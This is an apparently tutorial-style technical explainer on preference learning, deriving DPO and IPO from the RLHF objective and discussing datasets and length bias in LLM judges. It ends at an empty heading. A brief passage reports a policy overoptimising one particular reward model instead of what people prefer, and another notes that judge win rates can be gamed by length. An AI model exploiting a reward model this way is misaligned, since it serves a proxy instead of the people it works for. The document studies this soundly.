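# Learning from pairwise preferences without a reward model: DPO, IPO and the effect of preference data

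## Comparisons, reward models and the reference policy

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model that can already write fluent text learns which of its possible answers people prefer. It learns from comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a second model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which computes a loss directly from the comparisons and doesn't need the second model. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) followed within months, and dozens of related losses have appeared since. Together, these methods are known as direct preference objectives.

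Anyone who trains a model this way has to choose both a loss and a set of comparisons. Each comparison consists of two answers written by a person or model, and a judgment between them, also made by a person or model. The practical question is when the choice of comparisons matters more than the choice of loss.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

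$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

The probability a language model gives a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If each token has a probability of one half, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each token in this example adds −0.69, which gives −69 for 100 tokens and −139 for 200. The longer response has a lower total because it has more terms, none of which can be above zero, so a lower total doesn't by itself mean a worse response.

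The raw log-probabilities of a short and a long response mostly reflect their lengths. Dividing each response's probability by the probability another model gives it removes much of this effect, since two models that give every token the same probability have a log ratio of zero at any length. Small differences still add up. If one model gives every token 1.01 times the probability the other does, the log ratio is about 1 after 100 tokens and about 3 after 300.

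### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a judgement about which is better. The response judged better is called *chosen* and the other is called *rejected*.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found it "much easier" for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Contractors needed three to five seconds per choice. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, from 900 choices made in under an hour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their early labellers likewise struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute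 score, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Comparisons carry little information, at most one bit each. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a 2018 paper, put the rate at "a few hundred bits per hour per human". A choice also doesn't show how much better the chosen response was, and people who judge the same pair often disagree.

### The Bradley–Terry model

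Getting from choices back to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in this field starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a 50% preference, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with a difference in points predicting how often one player beats another. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points, using the conversion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

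Some consequences of the formula matter for direct objectives. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a score. No finite gap between two scores gives a predicted preference of 100%. And because every response gets a single score, the model can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

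Bai and colleagues tested whether the formula describes real choices by checking how often people preferred the response with the higher fitted score, at each size of gap between the scores. The results followed the formula very closely with helpfulness data alone, but the predictions were slightly under-confident when harmlessness data was mixed in. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human errors don't disappear as the gap grows.

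### The two-stage method

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Direct objectives replace the two stages that follow.

The first stage fits a *reward model* to the pairs. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

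where y_w is the chosen response (the winner), y_l is the rejected one, and 𝔼 stands for the average over the pairs. A pair with the chosen response ahead by 1 costs 0.31. With the chosen response behind by 1 it costs 1.31, and the push to correct it is also nearly three times as strong.

In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

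$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of this training stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it. One can estimate the divergence by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows large if the policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never would. It stays small if the policy merely stops producing some of the reference policy's responses. For example, a policy that keeps only the better half of the reference policy's output, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69.

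β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Suppose a change to the policy raises the average reward by 2 at a KL divergence of 10. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1 and the change pays off. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 5 and it doesn't. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues had a third reason. In some of their tasks, people judged only the style of a text, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

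The worry about unfamiliar responses is well founded. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy was learning to raise the scores of one particular reward model rather than to write responses that people prefer.

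The choice of pairs already mattered when training reward models. Ziegler and colleagues tested a reward model trained on fresh comparisons of the policy's output as the policy learned, and another trained only on comparisons of the original model's output. Labellers preferred the Reddit summaries from the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time, but there was no real difference on the simpler style tasks. Christiano and colleagues found something similar in the Atari game Pong, where an agent trained with only early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score.

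The second stage also takes a lot of computation. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs new responses from the policy throughout training. It also needs a value network to predict future reward, in addition to the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues made the value network as large as the policy. Newer algorithms drop the value network, as Liu and colleagues note, but still generate and score responses during training. DPO needs no reward model and generates no responses during training, but it keeps the reference policy and β.

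### Three recurring datasets

Reddit TL;DR is a summarisation dataset. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts and released 64,832 comparisons in which hired labellers judged short summaries.

Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless") comes from Bai and colleagues. Their crowdworkers chatted mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, choosing the more helpful response about 118,000 times and the more harmful one about 44,000 times.

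Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* without human judges. They gathered 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used GPT-4 to score the answers, which yielded 340,025 pairs.

The preference datasets differ in response length as well as size. By Cui and colleagues' count, the average response has 37 tokens in the TL;DR summarisation data, 95 in the helpfulness part of HH and 305 in UltraFeedback. If each token had a probability of one half, the difference in length alone would move a typical response's log-probability from −25 to −212. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still treats the older two datasets, TL;DR and HH, as standard test beds.

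### Win rates and the judges behind them

Researchers usually evaluate the finished model with further comparisons. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a competing one, written by another model or by a person. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the source of the competing responses.

Stiennon and colleagues had people compare model summaries with the Reddit posters' own. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. But the feedback models also wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their win rates by about 5 percentage points, and length explained roughly a third of the gap between the feedback and imitation models at 6.7 billion parameters.

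Human judges are slow and costly, so most papers now use a language model as the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Raw agreement overstates how reliable a judge is, because two judges who guess will also agree fairly often. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, and corrected for chance with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a κ of only about 0.48.

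Unlike random errors, a preference for long answers doesn't average out over many prompts. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. But length can still sway GPT-4. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

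They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths. This correction narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rate can still be gamed somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

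People also like longer answers, up to a point, so the problem is where language-model judges disagree with people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a model to make answers wordier while keeping their substance, and compared the judges' verdicts with those of human majorities. The judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

It is unclear whether newer judges still favour longer responses. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between extra length and the verdict for all 21 of their judges, though they used only one set of judging instructions. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which one response is a padded version of the other, so a fair judge should call a tie. It measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro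 +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Norman and colleagues tested all four models too, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement, which probably comes from the test pairs. MT-Bench responses differ in quality as well as length, and a judge may ignore length when one answer is clearly better but prefer the padded one when the two are otherwise equal. Soumik also found that most judges preferred formatted text to plain prose even more strongly than they preferred longer responses.

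Length bias is clearer in older results. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, allowing for answer order and favouritism towards GPT-4's own family. They found that one standard deviation of extra length would shift an even contest to roughly 54 to 46. That effect is small for a single comparison, but many published differences between direct objectives are also only a few points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) documents cases on Chatbot Arena data where uncorrected verdicts changed the ranking of models. Many early comparisons of direct objectives used GPT-4 as the judge, and when one reports both a higher raw win rate and longer responses, some of the gain may be due to length.

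## How DPO removes the reward model

In the second stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference policy. For any given reward, a short formula gives the best such policy exactly. DPO treats the policy being trained as the best one for some reward, uses the formula in reverse to find that reward, and adjusts the policy until the reward predicts people's choices.

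### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so the RLHF objective is one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

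The denominator on the right is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

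In terms of π*, the objective is

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

Here is an example with only three possible responses:

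| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 18% | 4% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 29% | 16% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 53% | 80% |

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches π* by trial and error instead of computing it.

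### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is called the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy does, and negative for those it makes less likely. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 1.03.

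The second term is the same for every response to a prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, the term cancels, and the sum that nobody could compute goes with it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to the form of a log ratio between two policies doesn't exclude any best policy. Rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant have the same best policy, and exactly one reward in each such family is an implicit reward, meaning that it has the log-ratio form. The proof requires a reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

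### The loss

DPO puts the trainable policy π in the place of π* and applies the same loss that would otherwise train the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here r̂ is the implicit reward of the policy being trained. The quantity inside σ is the *reward margin*, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy being trained and under the reference policy. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the reference policy never changes, so its two log-probabilities per pair can be computed and stored before training, which cuts peak memory by about half.

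At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the natural log-probability of a chosen response by 1, making it 2.7 times as likely, and lowers that of the rejected response by 2, making it 7.4 times less likely. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss falls to −log σ(0.3) = 0.554.

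These are large changes in probability, yet the predicted preference for the chosen response has only risen from 50% to 57%. Reaching 95% takes a margin of about 3, which at β = 0.1 means a relative shift of 30 nats between the two responses. This requires only a modest change per token, because the changes add up over the response. If both responses have 100 tokens, an average shift of 0.15 nats per token is enough, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one.

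Only the margin counts. The loss would also be 0.554 if the chosen response had lost 4 nats and the rejected response 7.

### The gradient

Write m for the reward margin of a pair and θ for the parameters of the model. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

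Training moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the log-probability of its chosen response up and that of its rejected response down. The weight σ(−m) sets the strength of the push. It equals the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice: 0.95 at a margin of −3, 0.5 at the start of training, 0.43 in the worked example and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly therefore dominate training, and pairs that it orders confidently and correctly hardly matter. (An appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with the sign reversed, which would have the opposite effect. The main text has it right.)

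The reference policy is frozen, so it affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, nothing would keep the policy near its starting point, and training could keep lowering the probability of rejected responses indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline without the weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On the summarisation task, it produced long strings of the word "when".

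The weight also determines the margin at which training settles. Suppose that many people compare responses A and B, and 73% of them prefer A, so the data include the pair in both orders. At a margin of 1 in favour of A, the 73% of judgements for A each have a weight of 0.27, and the 27% for B each have a weight of 0.73, so their effects on the margin cancel. A margin of 1 is also the gap in scores that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to a 73% preference. If everybody prefers A, the margin grows without limit because there are no judgements for B to offset those for A.

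A small β turns mild preferences into large changes in the policy. For a margin of 1, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B changes by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe the optimal policy as the reference policy multiplied by the annotator's preference distribution raised to the power 1/β. They trained a small network with DPO on simulated choices at β = 1, 4 and 16, and the resulting distributions matched the formula.

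### When the two methods share an optimum

The derivation assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, which is probably not exactly true. But DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum even if Bradley–Terry is false, provided that the reward fit has a finite minimiser. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved this in an appendix to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO.

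The proof makes no assumption about how people actually choose. The DPO loss of any policy equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, and every reward is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. So the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the one whose implicit reward fits the comparisons best. That policy is also the best policy for that reward, so it is the one the two-stage method would have returned.

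Preferences can form a cycle in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and both methods keep the responses' relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy.

The optimum that DPO shares with the reward-model approach can still be a poor one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) restates the equivalence for annotators with differing preferences, and Dumoulin and colleagues show how badly a single set of scores can serve such a group. They simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, and pooled their choices without recording who had made them. A model fitted as if there were one annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. Replacing the reward model with DPO would not fix this,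 because the problem is in the pooled comparisons.

The condition that a finite minimiser exists often fails in practice. Many prompts in real datasets have only one pair of responses and one judgement, and the fit to that pair keeps improving as the gap between the scores grows. The result of training then depends on when it stops and on what else limits the reward model or the policy.

DPO and RLHF with a learned reward model are equivalent only if they use the same preference pairs, β and reference policy, and each reaches its optimum. These conditions alone don't guarantee equivalence.

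Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that DPO and the two-stage method, which trains a reward model first, both reach the best achievable value of the RLHF objective if comparisons are unlimited and the models can represent the answer. With limited comparisons, the two methods can differ a lot. In one task they constructed, the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model that looks for such a sparse solution has an error of order (k log d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO has an error of at least order d/n, because the sparsity can disappear when the reward is rewritten in terms of a policy. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly 92/n against 10,000/n, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The example is built to favour the two-stage method, but it shows that methods with the same optimum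 can need different amounts of data.

The pairs also have to include the responses that the policy could produce. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the pairs only compare the first two. They work it out for the IPO loss, but the DPO loss in this example also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses. If the best ratio is 2.7 to 1, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0% is optimal, and so is one that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%. The comparisons don't determine the third response's reward in the two-stage method either, but the reward model still assigns it some score, right or wrong, and the KL-penalised objective then has a single best policy.

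Finally, the set of distributions the model can represent, called the policy class, has to contain the optimal policy. If it doesn't, the two-stage method has an advantage, provided its reward model is expressive enough. DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the limited one instead.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy of the two-stage method to give each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They are right that this condition can fail. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 nats relative to the rejected one. If the chosen response was 25 nats lower under the reference policy, perhaps because it is longer, it is still 15 nats lower under the optimal policy. A policy can therefore have a positive reward margin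 on a pair and still be more likely to produce the rejected response.

The condition may not separate DPO from the two-stage method. In their proof, Yang and colleagues count each pair in only one direction, so a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss and the DPO optimum is an infinite margin. Under that assumption, the two methods have different optima even when the condition holds. If the data include both directions in the proportions in which people choose, as in the 73% example, the two methods have the same optimal policy, and both leave the chosen response 15 nats behind. The condition seems to be a limit on what either method can do with a poor reference policy.

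### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs. Because the labels came from a classifier, they could measure the true reward, which is impossible with human preferences. They made 22 training runs across several methods, with β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and a target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

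DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. That version of PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum, because it directly optimises the objective that π* maximises, and π* has the highest reward possible at its distance from the reference policy. DPO's advantage therefore can't be due to a better objective, but it is evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, at least compared with the PPO implementations of the time. Strictly speaking, the task is also outside the equivalence result, because the classifier's labels never contradict each other and an unrestricted reward fit therefore has no finite minimiser.

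The second task was summarising Reddit posts from TL;DR with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. The preference data came from Stiennon and colleagues, who collected it on the outputs of a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 compared the new summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO changed less. The researchers used β = 0.5 instead of their usual 0.1 and barely tuned it. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

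For dialogue, Rafailov et al. trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH. The model that wrote the dataset's responses wasn't available to serve as the reference policy, so they fine-tuned Pythia on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the pairs. GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers to the chosen responses in the test set more often than not. DPO also did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for ordinary use. The comparison with PPO is weak on this task because the only PPO model they tested, a public one, did no better than untuned Pythia. They therefore treated the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

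Rafailov and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgements of the summaries with people's. The human judges were volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, and in 272 judgements they preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. A simple 95% interval runs from about 52% to 64%, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because two people judged most of the comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when the instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they didn't, so which method came out ahead depended on the wording. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise version for their main results because GPT-4 otherwise preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

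These experiments showed that DPO could compete with PPO on small models, though later comparisons against better-tuned PPO were less favourable to DPO. Wider use took longer. Lambert recalls that the paper came out in May 2023 and that people took until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work.

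## IPO and the problem of unanimous preferences

In DPO, a larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference policy. Azar and colleagues argued that β loses this effect when everyone who judges a pair prefers the same response, and they designed IPO to restore it.

### When every judgement agrees

When everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The margin is β times the change from the reference policy in the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so this change also grows without limit. The policy that minimises the loss therefore never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β.

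Small samples of people's preferences are often unanimous, even though people's preferences as a whole rarely are. If 80% of people prefer A to B and three people chosen at random judge the pair, all three pick A about half the time. With a single judgement, the observed preference is always 100%. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that with one label per pair, as in Anthropic HH, the minimiser of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference policy.

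In practice, models trained with DPO stay fairly close to the reference policy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to limits outside the loss, such as stopping training early or penalising large parameters. β still matters under these limits, because a smaller β requires a larger shift from the reference policy to reach the same margin. But the resulting policy is no longer the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF. In a small simulation, they added the same penalty to DPO and to RLHF with the true reward. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as the penalty grew.

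### Why a separate reward model helps

The two-stage method has the same problem in theory, since the best-fitting reward gap for a unanimous pair is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that the gap stays finite in practice because regularisation leaves reward models underfitted.

Suppose the reward model's training ends with a gap of 3 between two responses that were equally likely under the reference policy. The gap stays fixed in the second stage, so β works as intended. The optimal policy produces the better response 95% of the time at β = 1 and 57% of the time at β = 10. DPO has no intermediate step that fixes the gap, so only limits on the policy's own training can stop the margin from growing.

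This argument is plausible, but the paper has no experiment with a reward model to support it. The argument also depends on the reward model being underfitted by a reasonable amount, which the method does not guarantee.

### The ΨPO objective

To compare the methods, Azar and colleagues wrote down a general objective called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

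Here p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, and μ is the *sampling distribution* that the responses in the pairs come from. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much a given preference counts. The formulas omit the prompt x for brevity.

One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two scores, r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective becomes that of RLHF, which has the same optimum as DPO.

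The log-odds of a preference have no upper limit. Raising the preference from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to them, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and no finite β can offset them.

IPO uses the identity function instead, Ψ(q) = q. The first term of the objective is then the policy's mean *average win rate*. The average win rate of a response, w(y), is how often people prefer it to a response from the sampling distribution:

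$$w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big]$$

This is the RLHF objective with w(y) as the reward, so the earlier formula for the best policy applies:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can change the relative probability of two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/β). This limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and 1.1 at β = 10, however lopsided the preferences are. The derivation also doesn't assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

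### From the objective to a loss

One could estimate w(y) with a separate model and then use reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps, as DPO does. Taking the logarithm of the formula for two responses and subtracting removes Z:

$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\beta}$$

The quantity h is the log-ratio gap, and βh is the reward margin. Fitting h to the right-hand side with a squared-error loss would require the win rates, which are unknown.

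The solution is to replace w(y) − w(y′) with a single judgement, which is 1 if the person preferred y and 0 if they preferred y′. This target is wrong for any one pair, but the errors cancel over the whole sampling distribution μ. The gap h is a term for y minus a term for y′. When the squared loss is expanded, each term is multiplied by the judgement. If y and y′ are independent draws from μ, the judgements multiplying the term for y average w(y) over every possible y′, and those multiplying the term for y′ average 1 − w(y′) over every possible y. Because the mean of w over μ is one half, the two squared losses differ only by a constant.

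Each judgement can enter the loss in both orders. With the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

where h is now the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

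$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At β = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5 nats. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one when the gap is below the target, as in DPO, but lowers it when the gap is above the target.

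Azar and colleagues proved that this loss has a single minimum if the sampling distribution covers exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, far fewer than the reference policy can produce. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO therefore controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, a weakness it shares with DPO.

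### Two responses

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, and both the reference policy and the sampling distribution give each a probability of 50%. If everyone prefers A, its average win rate is 0.75, because half of its opponents are B, which it always beats, and half are A, which it ties. B's average win rate is 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so the IPO policy produces A with probability σ(0.5/β). If 80% prefer A, the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and the probability is σ(0.3/β). The table shows how often each method's optimal policy produces A.

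| β | DPO, 80% prefer A | IPO, 80% prefer A | DPO, all prefer A | IPO, all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 57% | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 53% | 51% | 100% | 51% |

When people disagree, β works for both methods. When they all agree, it works only for IPO.

The 80% column for DPO requires enough judgements to reveal the 80% preference. With one judgement at β = 1, the DPO optimum gives A a probability of either 100% or 0%, depending on who was asked, while IPO gives it 62% or 38%.

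The table also shows that the same β keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy in IPO than in DPO. When a preference is nearly even, the log-odds change about four times as fast as the probability, so IPO at a given β behaves roughly like DPO at 4β. Comparing the two methods at the same β therefore partly measures how far each one moves from the reference policy.

### The bandit experiments

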